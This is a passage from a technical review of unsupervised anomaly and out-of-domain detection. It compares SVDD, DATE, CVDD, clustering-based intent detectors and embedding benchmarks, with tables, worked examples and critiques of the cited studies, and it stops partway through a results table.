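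In *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016) describe the same transition from a nearly spherical boundary at large widths to a wiggly one as the width shrinks. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues, 2017) reports that too small a width flags too many normal points, while too large a width misses anomalies. At very small widths, nearly every training point helps to define the boundary (*A new bandwidth selection criterion for using SVDD to analyze hyperspectral data*, 2018), so the detector has more or less memorised its training data.

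#### Why normal texts can't set the width

People usually choose a setting like this by testing several values on held-out data. If that data contains only normal texts, the test measures false alarms but not missed outliers, so it can favour the wrong boundary. On the line, a single interval from −7 to 7 accepts 97.7% of normal texts, while two intervals, from −7 to −3 and from 3 to 7, accept 95.4%. The single interval scores better on this test, although it also accepts every text between −3 and 3.

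Researchers have proposed rules that choose the width from the training data alone. Burnaev, Erofeev and Smolyakov (2017), in *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection*, compared several. Their more successful rules replace the missing outliers with points drawn uniformly from the space around the data, then minimise

$$\frac{\text{share of normal points flagged}}{1-\nu} + \frac{\text{share of artificial outliers accepted}}{\nu}$$

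They tested the rules on 100 normal points from two overlapping clusters in five dimensions. The widths that minimised this quantity also gave a low error on separate test data. The rule still produced a reasonable width when the true outliers followed a normal distribution instead of a uniform one.

Uniform outliers are less useful for text embeddings. In five dimensions, the largest ball that fits in a cube fills 16% of it. In 768 dimensions, it fills practically none, so points drawn uniformly from the cube almost never land near the normal texts or in the gaps between topics. The detector rejects them all at nearly any reasonable width, so the second term no longer helps to choose between widths. Burnaev and colleagues also tested the rule on datasets with up to 1,909 dimensions, but they drew those anomalies from a uniform distribution too, so the results don't show whether the rule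 works for realistic outliers.

The text experiments give little evidence of how well a nonlinear kernel could separate topics in practice. Mai and colleagues used a linear OC-SVM, and Ruff and colleagues used a cosine kernel, which is equivalent to a linear kernel on vectors of unit length. Neither can draw a separate boundary around each topic.

### When a pretext task becomes too general

Pretext tasks may have a different problem with varied normal data. A network trained only on dogs to recognise rotated images relies on cues that fail on a truck. A network trained on nine classes of animals and vehicles may learn cues that work for almost any photograph, such as the sky usually being at the top. It could then also recognise rotations of the tenth class, so these outliers would get low anomaly scores.

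Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, propose this explanation for some of their image results. They compared Golan and El-Yaniv's method, which identifies the transformation applied to an image, with a nearest-neighbour detector that uses features from a network pretrained on a large labelled image collection. They first treated one class at a time as normal, then reversed the setup so that all classes but one were normal and the detector had no class labels. CIFAR-100 is a harder set of photographs that they group into 20 broad classes.

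| Images | Detector | One class normal | All but one normal | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Naming transformations | 86.0 | 61.7 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 92.5 | 71.7 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Naming transformations | 78.7 | 57.3 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbours | 89.3 | 71.0 | 18.3 |

Bergman and colleagues believe that the first detector does worse on varied data because its network learns to handle unseen classes, but they do not test this separately. A test could measure how accurately the network identifies transformations of the held-out class as the number of training classes grows.

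The nearest-neighbour detector's results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The detector isn't trained on a pretext task, so it can't over-generalise from one, and it doesn't draw a single boundary around all the normal data. Its AUROC still fell almost as far as the other detector's. Over-generalisation might explain the other detector's extra loss of about three points, but most of the fall must have another cause.

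The most likely cause is that the problem itself is harder. Adding training images can shorten the distance from a test image to its nearest neighbour but never lengthen it. The closest training images to a normal photograph of a dog are mostly dogs already, so adding other classes changes little. But if the detector should flag cats, adding dogs to the normal data may bring a cat much closer to its nearest neighbour, which would make it harder to detect with any method based on resemblance.

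#### From rotated images to replaced words

The same could happen with replaced-word detection. A discriminator trained only on sports news can learn which words are usual in sports. One trained on varied topics might instead learn general rules of grammar and word choice, which would apply equally well to an unfamiliar topic. DATE flags a text when its words look replaced, so it would then treat a fluent article on a new topic as normal.

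One boundary can also fail for a simpler reason that involves only vocabulary. With replacements drawn at random from 30,000 words, the best discriminator gives a word that appears once in 300,000 sports articles only a 9% probability of being original. Pooling sports with two other topics, one of which uses the word once in 1,000 texts, raises the word's average frequency to about one in 3,000 and the probability to 91%. The detector would therefore accept most of the vocabulary of every normal topic, and an outlier that shares words with any of them would look more normal.

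Both explanations are inferred from how DATE works, since no text experiment described here isolates either effect. DATE's poor results in Mai and colleagues' pooled setup are consistent with both, but CVDD, which has no pretext task, also did badly there.

The problem doesn't seem to affect all pretext tasks equally. Next-word prediction is also a pretext task, and in Wu and colleagues' tests it worked much better than DATE on the 150 pooled intents of CLINC150. It may be less vulnerable because the model has to predict the exact word. Recognizing that a sentence needs a noun next is enough to spot many random replacements, but not to predict which of thousands of nouns comes next.

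Reconstruction has a similar problem in industrial monitoring. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) covers sensor readings from plants with many normal modes of operation, and reports that a flexible network faithfully reconstructs even hard-to-detect faults. Its detector therefore uses reconstruction error only if the network passes a test of how well it generalises on held-out normal data.

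### Grouping similar classes

Further evidence comes from image experiments that vary how many classes count as normal. In *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*, Park, Moon and colleagues (2021) grouped handwritten digits into curly (0, 3, 8), straight (1, 4, 7) and mixed (2, 5, 6, 9), and CIFAR-10 classes into vehicles and animals. They trained on one group without its class labels and treated the other groups as outliers. Their method, CLAD, clusters the training images and then trains a classifier on the clusters.

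The table averages their AUROC results for these two datasets, along with results for one class at a time.

| Detector | Single digits | Digit groups | Single CIFAR-10 classes | CIFAR-10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM | 90.1 | 70.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 |
| Deep SVDD | 94.8 | 77.9 | 64.8 | 58.9 |
| CLAD | 91.0 | 94.2 | 66.9 | 73.9 |

Grouping similar classes should make detection easier in one respect, because a detector that treats both cars and trucks as normal doesn't have to tell them apart. CLAD does improve when similar classes are grouped, but OC-SVM and Deep SVDD get worse, most clearly on the digits. The problem can't simply have become harder if CLAD improves on it, so this is some of the best evidence that the older methods have trouble with the structure of pooled data. However, CLAD also uses a different network and score, so the clusters may not account for all of its advantage.

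The results on German traffic signs are less clear. Deep SVDD beat CLAD on three of six groups, with 69.7% against 66.5% on driving instructions, 73.4% against 64.9% on warnings, and 70.2% against 62.2% on a group of special signs. (The paper's text says that Deep SVDD did worst on special signs, but its table gives Deep SVDD the highest score there.)

The warning group has 15 classes, more than any other, so the number of classes doesn't reliably indicate whether a single sphere will work. Warning signs are all red-edged triangles, so they may form one visual cluster despite their different meanings. Visual similarity can't fully explain the results, though, because the special signs include an octagon, a diamond and an upside-down triangle.

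### Adding classes while the outliers stay the same

Treating all classes but one as normal, instead of just one, also changes the outliers. They now come from a single class, often one that resembles part of the normal data, instead of a mixture of many classes. Mai and colleagues' two setups for text differ in this way, and *Text-ADBench* uses the all-but-one design for 20 Newsgroups. A lower score in the all-but-one design could therefore reflect the choice of outliers as much as the variety of the normal data.

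Bagirov, Ivanov and Shpilman (2022) avoided this problem in an image experiment on CIFAR-10, reported in *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data*. They trained on one to four vehicle classes, always with all the animals as outliers, and then on one to six animal classes, always with all the vehicles as outliers. The table shows AUROC for the four one-class methods.

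| Detector | One vehicle class | Four vehicle classes | One animal class | Six animal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM | 74 | 57 | 60 | 67 |
| DROCC | 78 | 73 | 73 | 69 |
| CSI | 85 | 88 | 64 | 51 |
| OC-CNN | 90 | 82 | 76 | 74 |

DROCC trains against pseudo-outliers made by altering normal images. CSI combines contrastive learning with predicting which transformation was applied. OC-CNN trains a classifier to separate pretrained features from random noise.

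In Bagirov and colleagues' experiments, AUROC fell in six of eight comparisons as the number of classes grew, though four of those falls were eight points or less. It rose by seven points for OC-SVM on animals and by three for CSI on vehicles. These two results don't support the paper's conclusion that all the one-class methods get worse with more classes, and that OC-SVM declines most. Some of the loss may also come from having less data per class, since the training set had 2,500 images in total regardless of the number of classes.

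CSI is the method most relevant to over-generalisation because it relies on pretext tasks. On animals its score fell steadily from 64% to 51%, about chance, as expected if over-generalisation is the cause. But on vehicles it did slightly better with four classes than with one. If variety makes a pretext task too general, four vehicle classes evidently don't provide enough variety for the network to generalise to animals.

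Park and colleagues' study also found opposite results for OC-SVM on vehicles and animals. Its average fell from about 61% on single vehicle classes to 52% on all the vehicles together, but rose from 61% to 68% for animals. The reason may be where the classes lie in the feature space. If animals lie near the middle and the various vehicles lie around the edge, a boundary around all the vehicles would also enclose animals, while a boundary around all the animals would leave vehicles outside. Neither study checks where the classes lie.

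Bagirov and colleagues attribute OC-SVM's weaker results to its use of a single envelope around all the normal data. However, they used a linear kernel, which had outperformed a Gaussian one in their early tests. A linear OC-SVM's boundary is a plane, so the experiment can't show whether a Gaussian kernel would have enclosed each class separately.

### One pooled detector or one per class

In *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection*, Singh, Luo and Li (2021) found that training a separate detector on each class did not help on images, although it should if a single boundary is the problem and class labels are available. They trained DROCC and Deep SVDD on all the normal classes together, then trained separate copies on each class and flagged an image only if every copy rejected it.

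For CIFAR-10, they report the lowest and highest AUROC over many choices of normal classes:

| Detector | Two normal classes | Five normal classes | Nine normal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCC, pooled | 47–73 | 43–72 | 41–71 |
| DROCC, one per class | 42–69 | 38–70 | 34–69 |
| Deep SVDD, pooled | 41–76 | 34–71 | 31–68 |
| Deep SVDD, one per class | 41–75 | 35–69 | 36–59 |

(For DROCC with two classes, the ranges leave out one unusually high result of 83% to 84%.)

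Pooled DROCC has the better range throughout. Pooling gives Deep SVDD a higher maximum but a slightly lower minimum in every column, and without averages it is hard to say which version is better overall. The poor results of separate detectors could be explained by the fact that an outlier is accepted if any one detector accepts it. If each of nine detectors wrongly accepts a given kind of outlier 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one accepts it 61% of the time. Their scores may also be on different scales, so a loosely fitted detector accepts images the others would rightly reject.

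Singh and colleagues also claim to prove that pooling always gives a higher AUROC. The two topics on a line are a counterexample. For outliers at 0, separate distances from each topic's mean give an AUROC of almost 100%, and the pooled distance gives almost 0%. Their proof assumes that a pooled detector's probability is the average of the separate detectors' probabilities, which need not be true. They also argue that the separate detectors approach random guessing because they accept nearly everything as the number of classes grows. But that happens at a fixed threshold, and AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images.

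Their last experiment shows how much performance depends on the outliers. They photographed five kinds of recyclable waste, such as glass bottles and cardboard boxes, and assorted rubbish. With four recyclable kinds as normal and the fifth as the outlier, pooled DROCC averaged 61.3% and pooled Deep SVDD 57.9%. With all five as normal and rubbish as the outlier, the two detectors reached 90.6% and 90.1%. Both improved by about 30 points even though the normal data was more varied, because the rubbish looked very different from anything recyclable.

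## Recovering hidden groups with clustering and contrastive learning

A detector without labels has to learn the 150 intents of CLINC150 as one group unless it can infer which queries belong together. Several methods try to infer this by clustering. Results from detectors trained with the labels show how much knowing the groups could improve detection.

### What intent labels provide

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned language models to classify queries by intent. They then computed the mean embedding $\mu_k$ of each intent and scored a new query by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest mean:

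$$s(x) = \min_{k}\ (f(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)$$

All the intents share one within-intent covariance matrix, $\Sigma_W$. CLINC150's 100 training queries per intent would be too few to estimate a separate matrix for each.

The table gives AUROC, averaged over ten runs. The likelihood ratio is the method of Gangal and colleagues and uses no labels.

| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
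|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, nearest intent mean | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| Convolutional network, nearest intent mean | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4 | 97.7 | 83.5 |

On CLINC150, the best labelled detector leads the likelihood ratio by seven points and leads MDF, whose best result on the same queries was 84.4%, by 14 points. Some of its remaining errors are labelling errors in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast that is marked as out of scope even though there is a weather intent. Others are hard cases, such as a request to read a text message aloud, which the detector accepted although the assistant can send messages but not read them aloud.

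Podolskiy and colleagues found that, once RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on the intent labels, measuring a query's distance from a single mean for all in-scope queries worked about as well as using a separate mean for each intent. Fine-tuning had placed the intent means almost exactly at right angles to one another and about equally far from the origin, and a typical query had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the mean of its intent. In-scope queries therefore varied mostly in the 150 or so directions needed to tell the intents apart, and out-of-scope queries stood out in the other directions. RoBERTa did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

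This agrees with what Kamoi and Kobayashi found for images. It also suggests that a label-free detector needs a substitute for labels mainly to train the encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, and less to compute the score.

### Training with clusters in place of labels

In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022) first tested language models that score a query by its likelihood. They then trained an encoder with a clustering loss and a contrastive loss together. This encoder beat the likelihood scores and was competitive with detectors that use labels.

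Their final score comes from a Gaussian mixture model with one component. This model has a single mean and covariance matrix for all the texts, so it ranks them exactly as the pooled Mahalanobis distance does. The clusters affect only the training, much like the labels in Podolskiy and colleagues' single-mean version.

Jin and colleagues did not test on CLINC150. They chose the number of clusters and the balance between the two losses using validation data that included OOD examples, and someone without such examples might choose worse settings. They report results only for the best number of clusters, so it isn't clear how much a wrong number would worsen detection.

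Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Unsupervised Out-of-domain Detection through Pseudo Labeling and Learning*, developed the idea further and did test CLINC150. Their first stage learns $K$ cluster centres $\mu_k$ along with the encoder. For the embedding $e_i$ of query $i$, the share of the query that belongs to cluster $k$ is

$$q_{ik} = \frac{(1+\|e_i-\mu_k\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(1+\|e_i-\mu_j\|^2)^{-1}}$$

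They then compute a sharper target and train the encoder to match it:

$$p_{ik} = \frac{q_{ik}^2/f_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_{ij}^2/f_j}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_i, q_i)$$

where $f_k$ is the sum of $q_{ik}$ over all $n$ queries. Dividing by it stops large clusters from absorbing everything. If a query has squared distances of 1 and 9 from two equally large clusters, its shares are 0.83 and 0.17, and the targets are 0.96 and 0.04. Training therefore moves the query closer to the cluster it already prefers. This strengthens whatever grouping the encoder has found, including its mistakes.

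The contrastive loss is nearly the same as SimCSE's, with two dropout passes supplying the two copies of each query. The first stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

In the second stage, each query takes the number of its cluster as a pseudo-label, and the encoder trains as an ordinary classifier on these labels. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster mean. The whole second stage is the procedure of Podolskiy and colleagues with cluster numbers in place of intents. (The paper prints a separate covariance matrix for each cluster, but about 100 queries per cluster are too few for that, so the experiments must have used a shared or adjusted matrix.)

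### Pushing apart sentences that belong together

The two losses partly work against each other. The contrastive loss treats every other query in the batch as unrelated, so it pushes "what is my balance" away from "how much money do I have", although both have the same intent. The clustering loss is meant to bring them together.

The contrastive loss pushes the most similar queries apart most strongly. The force separating queries $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $\exp(\cos(h_i,h_j)/\tau)$. Suppose the two balance queries have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to "book a flight". With $\tau = 0.05$, as in SimCSE, the force between the balance queries is about 160,000 times as strong as the force between either of them and the flight query. With $\tau = 0.5$, which Lee and colleagues use, it is only 3.3 times as strong.

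Contrastive learning should also conflict with clustering much less when the normal data has many small groups than when it has a few large ones. In a batch of 128 random CLINC150 queries, a given query shares its intent with less than one other query on average. If the normal data were three equally common news topics, a given article would share its topic with about 42 others in the batch, and the loss would push all of them away from it.

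Applying the losses at different points in the network can reduce the conflict. Lee and colleagues cluster the encoder's vectors but compute the contrastive loss on the output of a small extra network, so the encoder can keep similar queries together while the extra network separates them.

Chen, Gui and Fan tested a similar arrangement on images in *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023). They trained on CIFAR-10 without labels and used four other image collections as outliers. Clustering the encoder's vectors instead of the extra network's output raised AUROC by 0.6 to 2.5 points on three collections and lowered it by 0.2 on the fourth. They trained with the contrastive loss alone for 1,000 passes through the data before adding clusters, because early clusters would reflect an encoder that had learned little.

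### When two intents end up in one cluster

Suppose a bank's bot handles three intents, and the embeddings have one dimension. Queries about balances lie at 1, 2 and 3, queries about freezing a card at 9, 10 and 11, and queries about exchange rates at 29, 30 and 31. A request to close an account, which the bot can't handle, lies at 6.

With $K = 3$, ordinary k-means clustering recovers the three intents, with means of 2, 10 and 30 and a variance of 0.67 within each cluster. The request at 6 is 4 away from the nearest mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16/0.67 = 24. No training query scores above 1.5, so the detector easily rejects the request.

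With $K = 2$, k-means merges the two closest intents. The means are now 6 and 30, and the shared variance rises to 11.3. The request at 6 lies exactly on a cluster mean, so it scores 0 and looks more normal than any balance or card query. The pooled mean caused the same error, but here it is confined to the gap between the merged intents. A query at 20, between cards and exchange rates, still scores 8.8, while no training query scores above 2.2. But that query scored 150 before the merge, so the larger shared variance has weakened detection there too.

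Splitting an intent does much less harm. With $K = 4$, k-means might put the balance query at 1 in one cluster and those at 2 and 3 in another. The account request then scores 24.5, almost the same as with the correct clusters. If the number of intents is unknown, it seems safer to guess too high than too low.

### Results with the intent labels withheld

Besides CLINC150, Lee and colleagues used two other query datasets, HWU64 (64 intents in 21 domains) and BANKING77 (77 closely related banking intents). They treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as normal and removed the labels. Queries from the held-out intents served as near-OOD outliers, and CLINC150's out-of-scope queries served as far-OOD outliers for all three datasets.

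| Normal data | Detector | Held-out intents, 25% normal | Held-out intents, 75% normal | Out-of-scope queries, 25% normal | Out-of-scope queries, 75% normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | DATE | 74.3 | 66.9 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| CLINC150 | MDF | 79.5 | 69.4 | 91.2 | 83.2 |
| CLINC150 | Clusters | 93.7 | 87.2 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| HWU64 | DATE | 69.9 | 63.0 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| HWU64 | MDF | 77.2 | 67.0 | 85.2 | 84.0 |
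| HWU64 | Clusters | 85.3 | 78.6 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| BANKING77 | DATE | 75.4 | 60.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| BANKING77 | MDF | 70.8 | 61.6 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| BANKING77 | Clusters | 88.7 | 70.3 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

The clustering method has the highest AUROC in every setting except out-of-scope queries with 75% of BANKING77, where MDF is 0.3 points ahead. Its lead is largest on held-out intents. All three detectors did worse on held-out intents than on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, although Larson and colleagues had objected that held-out classes differ too much from the normal ones to make a realistic test.

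#### Does variety cause the decline?

Held-out intents become harder to detect as more intents count as normal. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the normal data, which they argue hurts one-class methods because these methods don't represent the groups within it. But detection also gets worse with the clustering method. On BANKING77 it loses 18 points, more than DATE or MDF, perhaps because the intents are so similar that they are hard to cluster correctly. The set of outliers also changes with the share of intents that count as normal.

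The out-of-scope queries are a better test because they stay the same throughout. MDF on CLINC150 falls by eight points as the normal share rises from 25% to 75%, which is expected if a single boundary fits varied data poorly. None of the other eight scores moves by more than 2.2 points, and DATE on HWU64 improves. With fixed outliers, more variety therefore did little harm in most cases.

This doesn't rule out a larger effect when going from one intent to several, because even 25% of CLINC150 is about 38 intents. The training set also grew with the number of intents, which may have hidden some of the damage.

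#### Why the second stage helps

On CLINC150, training on pseudo-labels raised the average variance within a cluster from 3.5 to 9.9, which by itself should make outliers harder to separate. But the distances between clusters also grew, and the silhouette score, which compares a text's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, improved considerably. The extra space between clusters seems to explain why held-out intents are easier to detect.

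The classifier's own probabilities detected held-out intents less well than the Mahalanobis distance from the same encoder. With 75% of CLINC150 as normal data, MSP reached 76.5% and the Mahalanobis distance reached 87.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that wrong pseudo-labels harm the probabilities more than the distances.

### How many clusters to assume

The results in the table use the true number of normal intents as $K$, which someone without labels would not know. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried values of $K$ up to 300, with 75% of the intents as normal. More clusters generally gave better results, even beyond the true number (about 112 for CLINC150). This fits the example of the bank's bot, since extra clusters mostly split intents, while having too few forces some intents to be merged.

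They also trained a version of their detector on the real intent labels, using the same splits. With enough clusters, the label-free version came close to the labeled one on CLINC150's held-out intents, and it did about as well as the labeled one on HWU64 with out-of-scope outliers. This is better evidence that clusters can replace labels than a comparison with the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues reported, because their detector learned all 150 intents and so faced a different task.

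The number of clusters must have an upper limit. With 300 clusters, the CLINC150 training set has about 37 queries per cluster, and Lee and colleagues warn that even smaller clusters could leave the second stage with too few examples to learn from.

On images, Chen, Gui and Fan tried between 5 and 5,000 clusters for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and judged ten to be best, but the evidence for a sharp optimum is weak. With outliers from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ten clusters scored 97.8% in their comparison and 100 clusters scored 96.7%, but the paper's main results list only 96.6% for the method with ten clusters. Five clusters, which must merge classes, did worst on two of the four outlier collections but best on another, CIFAR-100.

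### Harder copies through adversarial augmentation

Dropout produces two very similar copies of a sentence, which the encoder can match without learning much. Zeng, He and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Out-of-Domain Detection*, make the copies harder to match. They first translate a query into another language and back, so that it returns with slightly different wording. They then shift the word vectors $x$ of both versions in the direction that increases the contrastive loss fastest:

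$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

For example, if $g$ is (3, 4) and the step size $\varepsilon$ is 1, the shift is (0.6, 0.8). The encoder then also has to give the shifted versions similar vectors. Values of $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 1.5 worked best. A larger shift may change a query so much that the pair no longer has the same meaning.

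The method needs intent labels, despite "self-supervised" in the paper's title, because the encoder also trains as an intent classifier. The contrastive loss uses a separate unlabelled pool. For the full version of CLINC150, the pool has 1,500 queries, including 250 real out-of-scope queries that are not marked as such. For a smaller version, it has 750 queries, including 100 that are out-of-scope.

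On the full version, a detector that fits a Gaussian distribution to each intent had an F1 score for outliers of 65.2 without the unlabelled pool. Training on the pool with the ordinary contrastive loss raised the score to 67.2, and adversarial copies raised it to 69.2. Training with labelled outliers gave 71.2. The unlabelled pool therefore gave most of the improvement that labelled outliers gave, provided it contained some outliers.

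It remains unclear whether the pool has to contain outliers. Zeng and colleagues varied its size but kept the share of outliers at about one in six, so the gains could come from training on real outliers or simply from more contrastive training. A label-free detector could still use the adversarial copies on ID text alone, since they require neither labels nor outliers.

### Clustering newer embeddings

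Newer encoders already place similar queries close together, so clustering may not require any further training of the encoder. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, leave theirs unchanged. It is a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters. They run k-means within each intent to get two clusters, since people phrase the same request in different ways, and draw a boundary around each cluster at the distance

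$$r = \text{mean} + \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}$$

where both are computed from the distances of the cluster's own queries to its centre. The detector accepts a query that falls inside any boundary. On CLINC150, StackOverflow questions and BANKING77, its F1 scores for outliers were between 0.85 and 17.12 points higher than those of earlier methods.

The paper calls this one-class classification, but k-means runs separately on each labelled intent, so the method needs the labels. A label-free version could cluster all the queries together, but it might merge different intents. The boundaries are also tight. On CLINC150, $\lambda$ is 0.5, so if the distances in a cluster were normally distributed, about 31% of its training queries would fall outside its boundary. Some of these would lie inside a neighbouring cluster's boundary, but many in-scope requests might still be rejected.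 Looser boundaries would accept more outliers, and each additional cluster gives an outlier another chance of being accepted, as with the separate detectors of Singh and colleagues.

Related work clusters embeddings for other purposes or other kinds of data. *ClusterMine* (2025) detects unfamiliar images without labels by searching a collection of text for concepts that match the normal images. *SPILL* (2025) uses large language models to group queries by intent, to help designers discover new intents. Its groups could serve as pseudo-labels for a detector like that of Lee and colleagues. The bank example suggests that splitting an intent would harm such a detector less than merging several.

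## What the benchmarks with large-model embeddings found

Feeding embeddings from a large pretrained model to a standard outlier detector is simpler than training an encoder on the normal texts. Three benchmarks test this two-step approach. Two of them also run CVDD and DATE on normal data pooled from several topics, so they provide the most direct evidence from text on whether pooling is what weakens those methods.

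### A fixed embedding and a standard detector

The embedding model's weights never change, so only the detector learns from the normal texts. A bank could send 10,000 unlabeled customer messages to an embedding service, store the vectors, and flag any new message whose vector is unusually far from them.

The embedding and the detector are both easy to replace, so the benchmarks try many combinations. Li and colleagues pair two embeddings, from BERT and from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with eight detectors. They also include three methods that work directly on the text, among them CVDD and DATE, and run all 19 methods on eight datasets. The August 2026 version of *Text-ADBench* pairs 33 embeddings with ten detectors on 12 datasets, and adds CVDD and DATE. Its embeddings range from averaged GloVe vectors to those from three OpenAI models and adapted versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral.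 Both benchmarks train their methods on normal texts only.

The most successful detector in the first benchmark is LUNAR, a trainable relative of the nearest-neighbour score. Suppose the three nearest training texts lie at distances 1, 1 and 6 from one message and 2, 3 and 3 from another. A detector that averages the distances gives both messages a score of 2.67. LUNAR passes the distances to a small graph neural network, which learns how to combine them by training to separate normal vectors from artificial outliers. It could therefore give the two messages different scores.

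### New topics, opinions and spam

The table shows AUROC from Li and colleagues. The BERT column gives the best of the eight detectors on each dataset.

| Normal data | Outliers | CVDD | DATE | BERT, best detector | OpenAI with LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, three topics | World news | 60.5 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 92.3 |
| BBC News, four topics | Entertainment | 72.2 | 90.3 | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| N24News, many topics | Food | 75.1 | 74.9 | 67.0 | 83.2 |
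| Texts expressing five emotions | Fear | 48.7 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 93.3 |
| Positive film reviews | Negative reviews | 49.0 | 51.9 | 49.6 | 64.7 |
| Positive Yelp reviews | Negative reviews | 53.5 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 94.5 |
| Legitimate email | Spam | 93.4 | 97.0 | 84.2 | 93.4 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 47.8 | 94.0 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

OpenAI embeddings with LUNAR beat DATE on six datasets, including by 11 points on AG News. Their AUPR on AG News is 69.2%, compared with 40.0% for DATE and about 12% for random guessing. DATE does better on both kinds of spam.

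DATE, which reads the text directly, beats all eight BERT-based detectors on six of the eight datasets, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that two-step methods with transformer embeddings consistently outperform direct ones. Results also depend on the detector. On AG News, OpenAI embeddings score only 46.8% with Deep SVDD and 52.1% with an isolation forest.

The larger number of dimensions doesn't explain OpenAI's advantage over BERT either. When Li and colleagues compressed the OpenAI vectors from 3,072 dimensions to BERT's 768, LUNAR's AUROC on AG News fell only from 90.7% to 89.0%, compared with 79.0% on BERT's vectors. (These figures come from a separate set of runs.) The local outlier factor's AUROC fell further, from 89.6% to 79.8%, close to its 77.1% on BERT's vectors.

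#### Topic diversity and telltale words

To explain which method wins where, Li and colleagues measure how varied the normal data is by the entropy of its labels:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of normal texts with label $k$. Three equally common topics give 1.58, and a single label gives 0. They also measure how much the outliers rely on a few telltale words, using the 20 words most specific to them. They argue that DATE does well on short texts with telltale words, such as spam full of phone numbers and prize offers, while rich embeddings do well when the normal data covers many topics.

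The first half of this account explains the result on text-message spam but few of the others. The emotion texts are just as short and have the highest telltale-word score, 0.087, yet DATE trails by 30 points on them. Email spam has a lower score than AG News, 0.024 against 0.040, yet DATE wins on email spam. Diversity is also a poor guide to where DATE wins. It is zero for four datasets, and DATE wins on the two spam sets but not on the two review sets.

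A simpler reading is that DATE is good at detecting spam. Spam can contain odd strings throughout, but an emotional text may express fear in only one word, and DATE's averaging would hide that word.

### Nineteen newsgroups against one

*Text-ADBench* has a much harder pooled test, which treats 19 of the 20 newsgroups as normal and misc.forsale as the outlier. DATE scores 51.5%, about chance, and CVDD with GloVe vectors scores 62.6%. The best of the 330 combinations of embedding and detector reaches 74.6%, using a nearest-neighbour score on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

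DATE's original tests include nearly the reverse of this one. With misc.forsale alone as the normal class (its "miscellaneous" subject) and the other 19 groups as outliers, DATE scored 86.0%. With the roles swapped, it scores 34 points lower. This looks like strong evidence that DATE can't handle pooled topics, and a shortage of data can't explain the drop, since the pooled version has 10,419 training posts.

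Some of the loss, however, probably comes from this choice of outlier. People advertise computers, cars and electronics in misc.forsale, and the normal data includes newsgroups about all three. An advertisement for a hard disk contains few words that are missing from posts about hard disks, so a detector trained on those posts has little to flag. The same problem could arise with computing as the only normal topic. When advertisements are the normal data instead, the outliers include posts about theology and gun control, whose vocabulary is absent from the training data.

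The two studies may also have prepared the posts or trained DATE differently. DATE appears to have run poorly throughout the newer benchmark. Five of the benchmark's datasets use encyclopaedia entries from DBpedia, with one type of entry as normal and 20,000 training texts. These conditions should suit DATE, but it averages 81.0%, while the local outlier factor on plain GloVe vectors averages 91.9%.

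Text-message spam gives a more direct check, because both benchmarks use the same source of messages, with about 3,000 normal ones for training and spam as the outlier. DATE scores 94.0% in one and 72.9% in the other. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a third version of the dataset and reports 96.7%. CVDD scores between 45% and 49% in all three studies, so the data probably doesn't explain the difference in DATE's scores. If something in the implementation or training lowered DATE's spam score by about 20 points, it may also have lowered its score on newsgroups, which was 51.5%.

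### Does the number of normal classes predict the score?

If these detectors fail because the normal data combines several topics, they should do well with one normal class and badly with many. The table groups the results of *Text-ADBench* by the number of normal classes. The "Nearest neighbour" figures are averages over all 33 embeddings. The benchmark gives no DATE result for Reuters.

| Normal data | Normal classes | CVDD (GloVe) | DATE | Nearest neighbour |
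|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 19 | 62.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| Reuters: earnings and acquisitions | 2 | 86.5 | – | 85.3 |
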